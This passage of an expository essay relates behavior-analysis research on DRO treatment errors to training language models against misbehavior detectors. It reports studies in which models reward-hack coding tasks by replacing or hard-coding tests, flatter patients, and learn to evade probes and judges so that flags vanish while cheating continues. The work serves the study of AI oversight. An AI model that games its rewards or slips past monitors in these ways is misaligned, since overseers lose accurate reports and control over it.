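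Hronek and Kestner (2025), in *A human-operant evaluation of commission and omission errors during differential reinforcement*, ran three experiments, each with six different people. They tested commission errors in two experiments and omission errors in the other, at 100%, 80% and 60% fidelity. Commission errors made DRO less effective for eight of 12 people, and omission errors did so for two of six.

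In the doctoral dissertation *Evaluation of Commission and Omission Errors During Differential Reinforcement of Other Behavior*, Hronek reports that commission errors often raised clicking above its baseline rate. With omission errors, some people clicked more than under error-free DRO, but still less than in baseline.

The schedules may explain why commission errors had the larger effect. During baseline, clicking could earn at most one point every three seconds, or 20 points a minute, no matter how fast someone clicked. Commission errors gave every click a fixed chance of a point, so clicking twice as fast earned twice as much. Omission errors made waiting less rewarding, but clicking still earned nothing.

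The difference was even clearer in DRA. O'Neill and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment in which students could click a target button or an alternative one. When the program made only omission errors, target clicking stayed low at every level of fidelity. When it made commission errors, with or without omission errors, students mostly clicked the target at 40% and 20% fidelity and seldom clicked the alternative.

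*Effects of Treatment Integrity Level and Error Type on DRO Efficacy* (O'Neill, 2025) compared commission, omission and combined errors directly. Combined errors did the most damage and, contrary to the earlier experiments, omission errors did slightly more than commission errors. A 2024 grant announcement from SABA, a charity that funds research in behavior analysis, described a plan to keep the level of fidelity constant across the three types, which would make this a fairer comparison than one between separate experiments. The points alone would not predict this result, since participants never earn points for clicking through omission errors. Missing points might have sent some participants back to the button to check whether it was working again. Because the difference was slight, the greater harm from commission errors in the earlier experiments should not be treated as a general rule.

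### The order of good and bad delivery

Hronek and Kestner also found that people's earlier experience affected how they responded to commission errors. Some participants started at 60% fidelity and worked up to 100%, while others went from 100% down to 60%. Those who started with the most errors were more likely to increase their clicking when errors occurred. Clicking also rose more often when fidelity dropped suddenly from 100% to 60% and then went up to 80% than when it fell gradually from 100% to 80% to 60%. The order made no apparent difference with omission errors.

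Someone who begins with many commission errors learns that clicking still earns points and has little reason to try waiting. Someone who begins with error-free DRO learns to wait, and may then click too rarely to notice when clicking starts to earn points. *Examining Effects of Fidelity Error Sequence during Differential Reinforcement of Alternative Behavior* suggests the same order effect in DRA, where starting with poor fidelity and improving may be worse than the reverse.

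This could partly explain why DRO stayed effective despite more errors in O'Neill's first experiment than in the earlier ones. Its participants always started a session with error-free DRO, which may have protected them from the effects of later errors. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but also point to their shorter DRO interval. In the earlier experiments, a person who stopped clicking could earn 20 points a minute, no more than clicking had earned in baseline. In O'Neill's experiment, stopping could double a person's earnings, so people had more reason to stop and learned sooner that stopping earned more.

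If the order effect also holds in treatment, a therapist should be most careful at the beginning. A parent who makes many mistakes in the first week and then improves might get worse results than one who starts well and becomes careless, even if both make the same number of mistakes. The experiments lasted minutes rather than weeks, so this is a reasonable precaution but not an established finding.

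### Random errors and blind spots

In the experiments, a programmed commission error meant that a point came immediately after a click and the timer restarted. An adult who misses a hit instead lets the timer run, so the boy may get a reward up to thirty seconds later. O'Neill and colleagues list this second kind of error, a reward at the end of an interval that contained the target response, among those that nobody has yet studied in DRO.

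Suppose the adult misses half of the boy's hits at random. If he keeps hitting himself twice a minute, he will get a reward about every 39 seconds, instead of every 52 seconds if the adult saw every hit. About 39% of these rewards will follow an interval in which he hit himself. He would still get rewards more often by stopping, because he would then get one every 30 seconds. Each hit, whatever its form, has a 50% chance of delaying the next reward.

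Now suppose she misses half of his hits because she sits on his right and can't see his left hand. Her overall error rate is the same, but he can earn every reward while hitting himself, as long as he uses his left hand. DRO would favor left-handed hits over right-handed ones, and her records would show the hitting coming to an end.

None of the experiments included anything like the unseen left hand, because the computer made its errors at random. A fast click, a slow click and a click in the corner of the screen all had the same chance of earning a point, so participants could learn to click more or less often but had no reason to favor one kind of click. This limits how far the results apply to training a language model against a detector with consistent blind spots. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026)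 notes that random errors leave the model no pattern to learn. DRO often remained effective at 60% fidelity, but that is no evidence that a detector with a 40% error rate would be good enough.

The experiments also can't show whether errors affect what people do instead of the target response, because the participants had only one button during DRO. An omission error leaves whatever the person was doing while waiting unrewarded, even if it was useful. Frequent omissions might therefore weaken a useful replacement behavior as well as the waiting itself, but testing this would require an experiment that counts at least one other response.

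## What a reward for no detected misbehavior strengthens in a language model

A developer who wants a language model to stop cheating on programming tasks has much the same choice as the adult who wants the boy to stop hitting himself. The developer can reward one specified kind of good response, as in DRA, or give a *no-flag reward* to any response in which a detector finds no cheating, as in DRO.

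### Training by reward

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probabilities depend on the model's *parameters*, usually billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first set the parameters by training the model to predict existing text, then often adjust them further with rewards.

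*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes training by reward as a repeated cycle. The model generates responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each response a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score is therefore a reinforcer in the same sense as the adult's attention was for the boy.

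As with the students who never pressed the second button, a reward can only strengthen behavior that occurs. Clay and colleagues rewarded several models for producing a line from *Forrest Gump*. One model produced it in 3.5% of responses before training and 99.9% afterwards. Another never produced it in 10,000 attempts before training and never did afterwards, because none of its responses during training earned the reward. A no-flag reward is therefore unlikely to strengthen a form of cheating that a model never tries.

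### From the boy to the model

| DRO with the boy | No-flag training |
|---|---|
| Hitting, the target response | Misbehavior, such as cheating on a task |
| The adult who watches for hits | The detector |
| Thirty seconds without a hit | One response without a flag |
| Attention at the end of the interval | A reward that makes the response more likely |
| Screaming during an interval without hits | A fault that the detector does not look for |
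| A hit that the adult misses | Misbehavior that the detector misses |

The comparison is imperfect. DRO runs in continuous time, so a hit delays the boy's next reward. In most training of this kind, each response is a separate episode, so a flag on one response doesn't affect the reward available for the next. The algorithm also has nothing that corresponds to hunger or distress, so the boy who cried over a lost penny and the animals that searched for food because food had arrived have no obvious counterpart in a language model.

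Training also uses far more responses. In one set of experiments described below, researchers sampled 1,024 responses at a time, 16 for each of 64 prompts. A boy on a 30-second DRO schedule would have to go more than eight hours without hitting to earn that many rewards. A large training run can involve millions of responses.

Developers usually reward a model for completing a task as well as for avoiding flags. Doing nothing would earn every reward under DRO, but it would earn none if the model also had to fix a computer program.

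### One score for the whole response

Psychologists disagree about why DRO works, but the rule that changes a language model is known exactly. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. A basic *policy gradient* algorithm samples a response, gives it a reward $r$, and changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

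The last term is the direction in which a small parameter change raises the log-probability of the response fastest. The *baseline* $b$ is typically the average reward, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The update strengthens responses that score above the baseline, making them more likely, and in effect penalizes those that score below it, making them less likely.

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

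$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(r-b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The same factor, $r-b$, multiplies every term. If a response contains a good answer and a rude remark, and the detector flags neither, the algorithm pushes up the probability of both.

Many developers use a version called *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). It samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that here too every token gets the score of the whole response. If the detector flags four of the 16 responses in a group, each token in the 12 unflagged responses gets about +0.58, and each token in the four flagged responses gets about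 −1.73.

### When the reward has nothing to do with the response

Rewarding a response that contains the rude remark pushes the model toward making the remark again, just as the reward at 1:10 pushed the boy toward screaming again. Whether the remark becomes more common depends on what happens over many responses.

Suppose that the reward is independent of the response and the baseline is fixed. The average update is then proportional to

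$$\mathbb{E}[r-b]\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)
= \mathbb{E}[r-b]\;\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0.$$

The sum on the right is the total probability of all responses. It always equals one, so its gradient is zero. Rewards unrelated to what the model does therefore have no effect on average, even though each one comes soon after some response.

The same cancellation happens with a real detector if a fault is equally common in flagged and unflagged responses. Suppose the detector flags 200 of 1,000 responses for cheating, and 10% of each group contains flattery. The average reward is 0.8, so the 80 unflagged responses with flattery each score +0.2 and the 20 flagged ones each score −0.8. The totals, +16 and −16, cancel even though most of the flattering responses received a reward. If all 100 flattering responses were unflagged, the total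 would be +20, and flattery would tend to become more common.

On average, the algorithm responds to contingency, the difference between the chance of reward with a behavior and without it. This also keeps Skinner's feedback loop from having a net effect, because a model that flatters more often receives more accidental penalties for flattery as well as more accidental rewards.

The effects of random rewards rarely cancel exactly in a finite sample. If a habit appears in 102 of 1,024 responses and a coin toss decides each reward, about 51 of the 102 will earn one, give or take five. This imbalance makes the habit slightly more or less likely, and the next round starts from there. If the changes are independent, their typical total after 100 rounds is about ten times the size of a single change, while systematic changes of the same size would add up to 100 times. Accidental reward can therefore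 still change a model, but the resulting drift has no preferred direction and accumulates more slowly.

### Seventy good, twenty flagged, ten missed

Undetected misbehavior is systematically rewarded. Suppose a model is asked to fix a program so that it passes a set of tests. In 70% of its responses, it makes an honest attempt. In 20%, it deletes a test that would have failed, and the detector always flags this. In 10%, it writes the expected answers directly into the program, and the detector never flags this.

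The simplest way to train on these responses is to discard the flagged ones and train the model to imitate the rest. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists one such method, STaR, which keeps successful reasoning and trains on it. If the model learns to match the remaining responses exactly, the honest share becomes $70/80 = 87.5\%$ and the share of undetected cheating $10/80 = 12.5\%$.

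Training has cut cheating from 30% to 12.5%, but undetected cheating has grown by a quarter, from 10% to 12.5%. The detector caught two-thirds of the cheating before training and now catches none. Because flags have fallen from 20% to zero, the developer could easily conclude that the model no longer cheats. Further rounds change nothing because every remaining response earns the reward.

Undetected cheating grows more when the detector flags more of the original responses. If 10% of them were honest, 80% were flagged cheating and 10% were undetected cheating, the same procedure would leave the model cheating undetected half the time.

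If a detector's misses are random, each further round of training keeps reducing cheating. Suppose the detector in the first example still misses a third of all cheating, but every instance has the same chance of escaping. One round again leaves 12.5% cheating. The detector can still catch two-thirds of what remains, so a second round reduces it to about 4.5% and a third to 1.6%. A detector that misses one particular kind of cheating, like the adult who couldn't see the boy's left hand, leaves cheating at 12.5% however many rounds the developer runs.

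Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of errors in automatic scoring and reach a similar conclusion. Random errors mostly slow learning, whereas rewards for bad responses that the model can learn to produce can stall or ruin training. They also describe a theoretical result for random errors. In the terms used for DRO, let $c$ be the chance of a commission error on a bad response and $o$ the chance of an omission error on a good one. The speed of learning is proportional to

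$$1-c-o.$$

Learning depends on the chance of reward for a good response minus the chance for a bad one. It stops when this difference is zero and reverses when it is negative. In O'Neill's experiment, the difference was 0.2 at 60% fidelity and −0.2 at 40%, although the participants' earnings also depended on how fast they clicked.

### The update rule matters

Imitating the unflagged responses keeps the ratio of honest work to undetected cheating at seven to one. Other update rules can change that ratio.

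Consider a simple model that gives each of the three kinds of response a number, called a *logit*, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. This conversion is called a *softmax*. The average reward is 0.8. The average policy gradient step of size 1 changes each logit by its probability times the difference between its reward and 0.8:

- honest work: $0.7 \times (1-0.8) = +0.14$
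- flagged cheating: $0.2 \times (0-0.8) = -0.16$
- undetected cheating: $0.1 \times (1-0.8) = +0.02$

The reward raises the logits of both kinds of unflagged behavior, but it raises the logit for honest work seven times as much because the model samples honest work seven times as often. When the logits are converted to probabilities, undetected cheating falls slightly, to about 9.5%.

Chen and colleagues analyze a different rule, which multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta(r-b)}$ and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. This rule changes the probabilities of two responses with the same reward by the same factor, however common they are, so the probability of undetected cheating rises.

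| Update | Honest work | Flagged cheating | Undetected cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Imitate only unflagged responses | 87.5% | 0% | 12.5% |
| One exponentiated step of size 1 | 80.1% | 8.4% | 11.4% |
| One plain softmax-gradient step of size 1 | 74.7% | 15.8% | 9.5% |

With small steps, the exponentiated rule is connected to DRO through contingency strength. The share $s$ of responses that contain a behavior initially changes at a rate of $s(1-s)$ times the behavior's contingency strength. For undetected cheating, the contingency strength is $1 - 70/90$, or about +0.22, and the rate is +0.02.

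The fall under the plain rule is not very reassuring, because it happens only when honest work is more common than undetected cheating. If the two shares were swapped, the rule would favor the cheating. The fall also depends on treating all honest work as one response, though an honest programmer can fix a program in many ways, while a trick may look the same each time. Suppose there were 70 different honest responses and 20 different flagged ones, each with a probability of 1%, and a single undetected trick with a probability of 10%. The same plain step would then raise the trick's probability to about 10.2%.

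In a real network, complete responses share parameters instead of each having a separate logit, so making one honest solution more likely usually makes similar ones more likely too. The three-way example shows that undetected misbehavior can grow under a no-flag reward, but we can't use it to predict how much that misbehavior will grow in a particular model.

### When cheating also completes the task

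A reward for completing the task can make this problem worse. Suppose the model earns a reward only if the program passes its tests and the detector raises no flag. Honest attempts pass the tests 40% of the time, but hard-coding the expected answers always passes.

If the developer again trains only on rewarded responses, she keeps 28 honest ones and all ten undetected cheats out of every 100. Undetected cheating rises from 10% to 26% after one round, 47% after two and 69% after three, although the detector raises no flags after the first round.

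Without the task reward, undetected cheating stopped growing once the flagged kind was gone, because honest work then earned just as much. With the task reward, undetected cheating keeps growing because it earns more than honest work. The detector removes a competing way to cheat, and the task reward then strengthens the cheating that remains. If undetected cheating usually failed the tests, the task reward would reduce it instead. Training experiments are needed to show whether real detectors and tasks produce this pattern.

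### Training on coin tosses

Accidental reward is harder to test with a real detector, because its flags are usually related to something in the responses. The nearest test is to reward responses at random, much like feeding a pigeon at fixed times regardless of what it does.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model, on math problems. Each response had a 50% chance of earning a reward, whether or not the answer was right. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the researchers rewarded correct answers.

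The model also came to write Python code more often. Before training, it did so in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. Answers with code were right about 61% of the time, and answers without it about 28%. Under random rewards, the share with code eventually reached as much as 95.6%. When Shao and colleagues instead made the untrained model begin each answer with a statement that it would use Python, its accuracy rose by 15 points. Much of the improvement from training may therefore have come from the model writing code more often, as it already tended to do.

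Other model families, including Llama and OLMo, gained little from random rewards or became worse. When Clay and colleagues trained OLMo 3 with random rewards on 100 math prompts, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 86% to about 32%. Its scores for general knowledge and following instructions fell by only two or three points. When they trained it on 10,000 varied prompts, its performance collapsed on all three measures.

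The starting score for the Qwen model is also in dispute. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu included the experiment in a critique of papers reporting gains from reinforcement learning, and argued that such gains should at least exceed what a better prompt achieves without training. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the experiment, gives the two starting scores as 49.4% and 64.3%. If the higher one is right, random rewards added about 6 points and correct rewards about 14.

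### Why would random rewards help?

The calculation above says that random rewards should have no effect on average, so the growth of the Python habit needs another explanation.

Clay and colleagues suggest that common responses become more likely because the model samples them more often, so they receive accidental rewards more often. This explanation resembles Skinner's feedback loop, but it leaves out accidental penalties, which also fall more often on common responses.

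Shao and colleagues propose that the cause is *clipping*, a safety limit in GRPO. The algorithm uses each batch of responses for several updates. Once a token's probability has risen by 20% since the batch was sampled, the algorithm ignores further updates that would raise it. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024. A token with a probability of 0.85 would reach it at 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the limit never applies. Clipping could therefore make random updates favor common habits. When the researchers removed clipping, performance did not meaningfully improve on average, although individual runs varied widely and some did well by chance.

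Chen and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with the same model. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They found that clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and calculated that its contribution was at least 17 times smaller than the rest of the training signal. They concluded that clipping makes the model's responses less varied but doesn't explain the gains.

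Another explanation is *contamination*, meaning that a model saw the test problems before the experiment. Gupta and Joshi report that when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Random rewards might then have made the Qwen model more likely to recall answers it had memorized. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports signs of memorization in two Qwen models but not in Llama or OLMo, which supports this explanation. Shao and colleagues' results are also consistent with it, since the gains largely vanished on a contest written after the models' training data ended.

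Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that random rewards also improved accuracy on newly generated arithmetic problems in some versions of OLMo 2. One version started at 13.5% accuracy, and its gain averaged 26.8 points across eight runs. Most of that gain came from four runs, which ended between 59% and 77.5%. Across 12 versions from the same stage of training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8.

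Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards should do less damage to a stronger model because more of its responses are correct, so fewer wrong answers get rewarded. In support, they report gains in a strong version of Llama and no comparable gains in a weaker Qwen model. But Shao and colleagues had already pointed out that when most rewarded answers are correct, most penalized answers are too. A high share of correct answers therefore does not by itself make random rewards push the model in a particular direction.

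Mao and colleagues tested whether the quality of the responses alone could explain the difference. They gave two versions of OLMo 2 the same responses and random rewards. With one set of responses, the later version gained an average of 4.5 points, compared with 0.6 for the earlier version. With the other set, the average gains were 13.7 and 2.9 points, so something about the model being trained must also matter. They suggest that some models already have abilities they seldom use, and that chance updates can make these easier to use.

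Drift may account for part of this. The calculation shows that a single parameter update is zero on average, but average accuracy can still change over hundreds of updates because accuracy can respond unevenly to equal changes in opposite directions. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain more than 80. Drift would be expected to produce wide differences between runs, as seen here, but these differences don't rule out the other explanations.

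These experiments leave open the possibility that no-flag training will strengthen a habit that nobody meant to reward. If clipping is responsible, the habits most likely to be strengthened are those that are already common, like the lever pressing of Davis and Bitterman's control rats. But the researchers measured mathematical accuracy and the use of Python, not deception or cheating, and the effects differed greatly from model to model.

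When the only reward is for avoiding flags, accidental strengthening is also limited as flags become rarer. Under GRPO, a group in which every response earns the same reward produces no update, since no response scores above or below the average. If the detector flags 20% of responses at random, only about 3% of groups of 16 will contain no flag. If it flags 2%, about 72% will contain none. Adding a task reward can keep the updates going, because unflagged responses can still differ in whether they complete the task.

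## Experiments that train language models against a detector

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues described an early attempt to train a language model against a detector, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. The model wrote out its reasoning before it answered, and it lost reward when the detector found a plan to cheat there. The reasoning then changed so that the detector did not flag it. As Wong and colleagues note, a model can keep cheating despite such a penalty. Later experiments have looked at how often this happens, and at when training against a detector makes a model honest instead.

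### Three tasks with a loophole

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model with about four billion parameters, on three tasks prone to *reward hacking*, or scoring well in a way the designers did not intend.

| Task | What the designers wanted | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | A program that passes the tests | The model can replace the tests with its own |
| Medical chat | Advice that agrees with a physician's answer | Half the reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess |
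| Biography | A detailed, accurate and well-written paragraph | Detail counts double, so invented facts pay |

Each version of an experiment had ten runs with different random seeds. Each training step used 16 responses to each of 16 prompts, and the model answered without written reasoning. With no detector, every coding run on the standard problems ended in reward hacking. In the biographies, the detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of claims that Wikipedia supported fell from 23% to 11%.

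The researchers then added one of two detectors. A *probe* is a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity while it writes. A *judge* is another language model, here a much larger one from the same family, that rates how suspicious the finished response is. In the simplest version, each flag reduced the model's reward by as much as a correct answer raised it.

Penalizing flagged responses amounts to rewarding unflagged ones. The researchers trained with GRPO, in which only reward differences within a group of responses matter, so taking three points from every flagged response has exactly the same effect as giving three points to every unflagged one.

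Most of the coding runs still ended in reward hacking. Wong and colleagues counted a run as reward hacking if cheating responses outnumbered correct ones, or if the model had nearly stopped giving correct answers. The model solved slightly more problems after training with the judge than it had before, and slightly fewer after training with the probe. In both cases it solved fewer than when it trained on the same problems without the loophole.

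Part of the reason was evasion. The judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training in three of the runs that used it. Three other judges not used in training lost 30% to 34% of their accuracy on the same responses, so a developer can't always catch the problem by using a new judge.

### What a penalty has to outweigh

Evasion is not the only way for a penalty to fail, because cheating may still pay after the penalty. Suppose that a cheat always earns the task reward $R$ and that an honest attempt earns it with probability $s$. The detector flags a cheat with probability $t$ and an honest attempt with probability $f$, and each flag costs $P$. A cheat then earns $R - tP$ on average and an honest attempt earns $sR - fP$, so honesty pays better when

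$$(t-f)\,P > (1-s)\,R.$$

The difference $t-f$ equals $1-c-o$ from the previous section, because a missed cheat is a commission error and a false alarm is an omission error. The right-hand side is what the model loses by being honest.

Wong and colleagues estimate that about 35% of honest coding attempts succeeded around the time that cheating began to rise rapidly. With a penalty equal to the task reward, $t-f$ therefore had to exceed 0.65. The table compares this threshold with the detectors' performance before training, and with artificial detectors that make random errors.

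| Detector | Flags a cheat | Flags an honest attempt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 51% | 10% | 0.41 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 0.64 |
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Random errors, 50% accurate | 50% | 50% | 0 |

With the probe, cheating brought more reward than not cheating from the start, so the model didn't need to evade detection. With the judge, the two brought almost equal reward, and a small drop in the judge's accuracy was enough to make cheating more rewarding.

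The larger the penalty, the smaller the required difference. A penalty half as large as the task reward requires a difference of 1.3, which no detector can reach. When Wong and colleagues tried penalties this small, the model learned to cheat anyway, without first learning to evade the detector. A penalty twice as large as the task reward requires a difference of only 0.33, which both detectors met before training.

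*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit the same arithmetic. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems, using a prompt that permitted shortcuts such as printing the expected outputs for the example inputs. The model earned one point when its program passed the visible tests and lost points, up to a set maximum, depending on a probe's score. Under effective penalties, about 30% of attempts passed honestly, so the maximum penalty times $t-f$ had to exceed roughly 0.7.

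With a maximum of half a point, even a perfect detector would not meet the requirement. After 120 training steps, 81% of the passing solutions were cheats, about the same as with no detector. With a maximum of one point, a very good detector just meets the requirement, and the share of cheats was 30%, then zero after longer training. With maximums of two and ten points, the share was between 1% and 5%.

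### Errors that a model can learn

Wong and colleagues made their artificial detectors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. The versions with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat real detectors of equal or higher accuracy, both at suppressing cheating and at improving the model's programming.

The result for the 70% version is the more surprising of the two. This version gave the model less incentive to be honest than the judge did, at least judging by the judge's performance before training, and the model should still have earned more reward by cheating. Yet it did at least as well as the judge, which is stronger evidence of how much the judge deteriorated than of how good a 70% detector is.

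A detector that misses at random does not get worse during training, because its misses have no pattern for the model to learn. A real detector's misses depend on features of the response, and training makes the features that escape detection more common, as with the boy's unseen left hand.

Wong and colleagues found some direct evidence of this by searching through the responses. They had a language model list features of the text, then tested whether each of 70 features was associated with the judge's mistakes on cheating responses. They found weak associations for 37. Several features associated with missed cheating became more common when the judge was used in training, and one rose from 5% of cheating responses to 29%. The resulting list is roughly the kind of inventory that Ingvarsson and Fernandez wanted for children receiving response-independent rewards.

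Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out where random errors eventually lead under GRPO. If $p$ is the share of bad responses, $\eta$ the step size and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the group's rewards, then in their simplified model $p$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{1-c-o}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

As long as $1-c-o$ is positive, bad responses eventually die out, and more errors only slow this down. With a 50% accurate detector, $1-c-o$ is zero and the model learns nothing. Rad and colleagues added random errors to the tests in a programming task and found the turning point at zero, as predicted.

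Training ends up with worse results than the theory predicts. Gupta and Joshi report that the model in that programming task scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With $1-c-o$ at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were omissions and 14.6 when most were commissions. They also describe a Llama model that collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although the theory predicts only slower learning.

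When a checker's errors are predictable, its initial error rate can be badly misleading. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on long sums with decimals and planted known flaws in the program that checked the answers. Omission errors did little lasting harm, even when predictable. If the checker rejected right answers in one format, the models learned to use another. Predictable commission errors did much more damage. When the checker also accepted answers that were close to correct, it was approving nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, and the models stopped improving.

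Another flawed checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word. Gupta and Joshi report that a model that reached 85.6% accuracy with a sound checker reached only 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python". The model put "Certainly" in front of arithmetic that was mostly right, but for "python" it began writing code and making up the output. Although the checker rewarded only a single word, training strengthened the whole way of answering that came with it. The word was rare at first, so testing the checker before training would have shown a low error rate.

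The model also learns to exploit a flaw only if doing so is rewarded reliably. When the checker accepted a planted word only half the time, the model did not exploit it. Egashira and colleagues also found cases in which one checker made strictly more errors than another but did less harm.

### Stronger penalties and dropped responses

If light penalties fail because cheating still increases the reward, heavier ones should make cheating rarer. Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, the sensitivity of the detector and how a flag affected training. Cheating became rarer as the detector's share of the total reward grew, but when the detector was a probe, a larger share also went with more evasion. They measured evasion by how much lower the probe scored the trained model's internal activity than the original model's on the same text.

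The strongest setting was a graded penalty, which reduced the model's reward in proportion to the probe's score, at twice the usual weight. In 40% of those runs, the model degenerated until it gave only wrong answers. Almost every response received some penalty, and the average penalty was close to the reward for a correct answer. Most of the responses that the probe flagged in these runs did not involve cheating.

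This can happen because GRPO scores each response by comparing its reward with the group's average. Suppose that 14 of 16 responses are honest but wrong attempts with a reward of −1 after the penalty, and that two make no real attempt and get a reward of 0. The average reward is −0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the non-answers score about +2.6 and the attempts about −0.4. Training then makes non-answers more common, although they earned no reward. An empty answer passes the detector, just as doing nothing meets the boy's goal of thirty seconds without hitting.

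Degeneration was rare outside the extreme settings. It occurred in 12 of Wong and colleagues' 670 runs. All 12 were in the coding task, and two had a different cause.

A gentler option is to drop flagged responses from the update, so that they don't change the probability of anything. This completely prevented the shift in the model's internal activity when the detector was a probe, but the model still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the beginning. It brought no benefit when the detector was a judge.

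Dropping flagged responses can fail even when the detector makes no mistakes. Wong and colleagues used the true labels to remove every instance of reward hacking, and four of ten runs still ended in reward hacking. They counted a response as reward hacking only if it replaced the tests and its program failed the real ones. The training data therefore still included responses that replaced the tests but also solved the problem, as well as unsuccessful attempts to replace the tests.

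Dropping the successful cheats may even have made replacing the tests look better than it was. Suppose the model solves 20% of problems whether or not it replaces the tests. Out of 100 responses that leave the tests alone, 20 earn the reward. Out of 100 that replace them, 20 solve the problem, 70 are successful cheats and 10 fail. After the 70 are dropped, 20 of the remaining 30 earn the reward. The contingency strength for replacing the tests is then 0.67 − 0.20 = +0.47, even though replacing them didn't help the remaining responses.

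A penalty would have counted those 70 responses against replacing the tests. A broader label would also have helped, because the detector would have flagged the attempts too. Jiang and colleagues argue for such labels. When they trained detectors only on successful cheats, most did worse than chance at telling attempted shortcuts from honest work on the same problem.

Another run shows that a detector can become worse at recognizing cheating even when the model doesn't cheat. With a very sensitive probe, the model never took up cheating, so every flag was a false alarm. Flags fell from about 60% of responses to almost none. But when Wong and colleagues tested the probe on known examples of cheating, the share it recognized had dropped from 89% to 48%. A developer who watched only the model's behavior and the flags would have missed this decline.

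### Redesigned training

Wong and colleagues used these lessons to redesign training for medical chat and biographies. They made the detectors more sensitive, replaced some hard prompts with easier ones, and used a more capable judge. When the detector was a probe, they also dropped flagged responses instead of penalizing them.

Easier problems help because honest work earns more reward. In the inequality above, a higher $s$ means the model gives up less by being honest. In the coding task without a detector, 60% of runs ended in reward hacking when the problems were easy, compared with all runs when the problems were hard. Doubling the length of training on the easy problems hardly changed the 60% rate.

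More capable judges also remained more effective during training. Four judges had performed similarly on a fixed set of responses before training, but the coding model solved 19.4% of problems after training with the most capable judge and 12.7% after training with the original one.

In medical chat, the original probe did not reduce sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. Compared with training without a detector, the redesigned probe reduced it by 22 percentage points and the redesigned judge by 23. Both brought it down to about the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of medical accuracy. The redesigned probe did this with a threshold so low that it flagged 48% of acceptable answers along with 75% of sycophantic ones.

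In the biography task, the best judge cut hallucination by 86 points, while the best probe cut it by nine. The 86-point drop depends on a narrow definition, which counted a biography as hallucinated only if it was packed with detail and Wikipedia supported less than 20% of its claims. Training with the best judge stopped the model from padding its biographies with invented facts, but Wikipedia still supported only 32% of its claims on average, up from 23% before training and below the 49% it reached when the reward did not count detail double.

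### The same score with and without cheating

A developer running such a program would normally follow the detector's score. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, tested whether a low score means the model has stopped cheating. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on short programming problems with one visible test and additional hidden tests. They counted a response as cheating if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one.

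Two of Zhou and Tao's detectors estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final answer, since an answer copied from the visible test is available from the start. One measured this at five points and the other at a single point. The third was a probe. All three had passed the same check beforehand, ranking a cheating response above an honest one about three times in four. Zhou and Tao ran each method three times and examined 128 responses at the end of each run.

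| Detector used in training | Median detector score | Cheating in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Early answer, five points | 0 | 16%, 94%, 88% |
| Early answer, one point | 0 | 93%, 13%, 9% |
| Probe | Nearly 0 | 95%, 97%, 96% |
| None (one run) | – | 98% |

All six runs with the early-answer detectors finished with a median detector score of zero, while cheating ranged from 9% to 94%. Runs that used the same detector differed only in their random seed. In the runs with a lot of cheating, the model had learned to get a low score while still cheating. The average scores were no more useful than the medians for identifying these runs. With the single-point detector, the run with the most cheating had the lowest average.

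The probe failed for a simpler reason. The researchers had validated it at one place in the model's output but read it at another during training, where its score was almost zero from the first step, so it could not influence the model.

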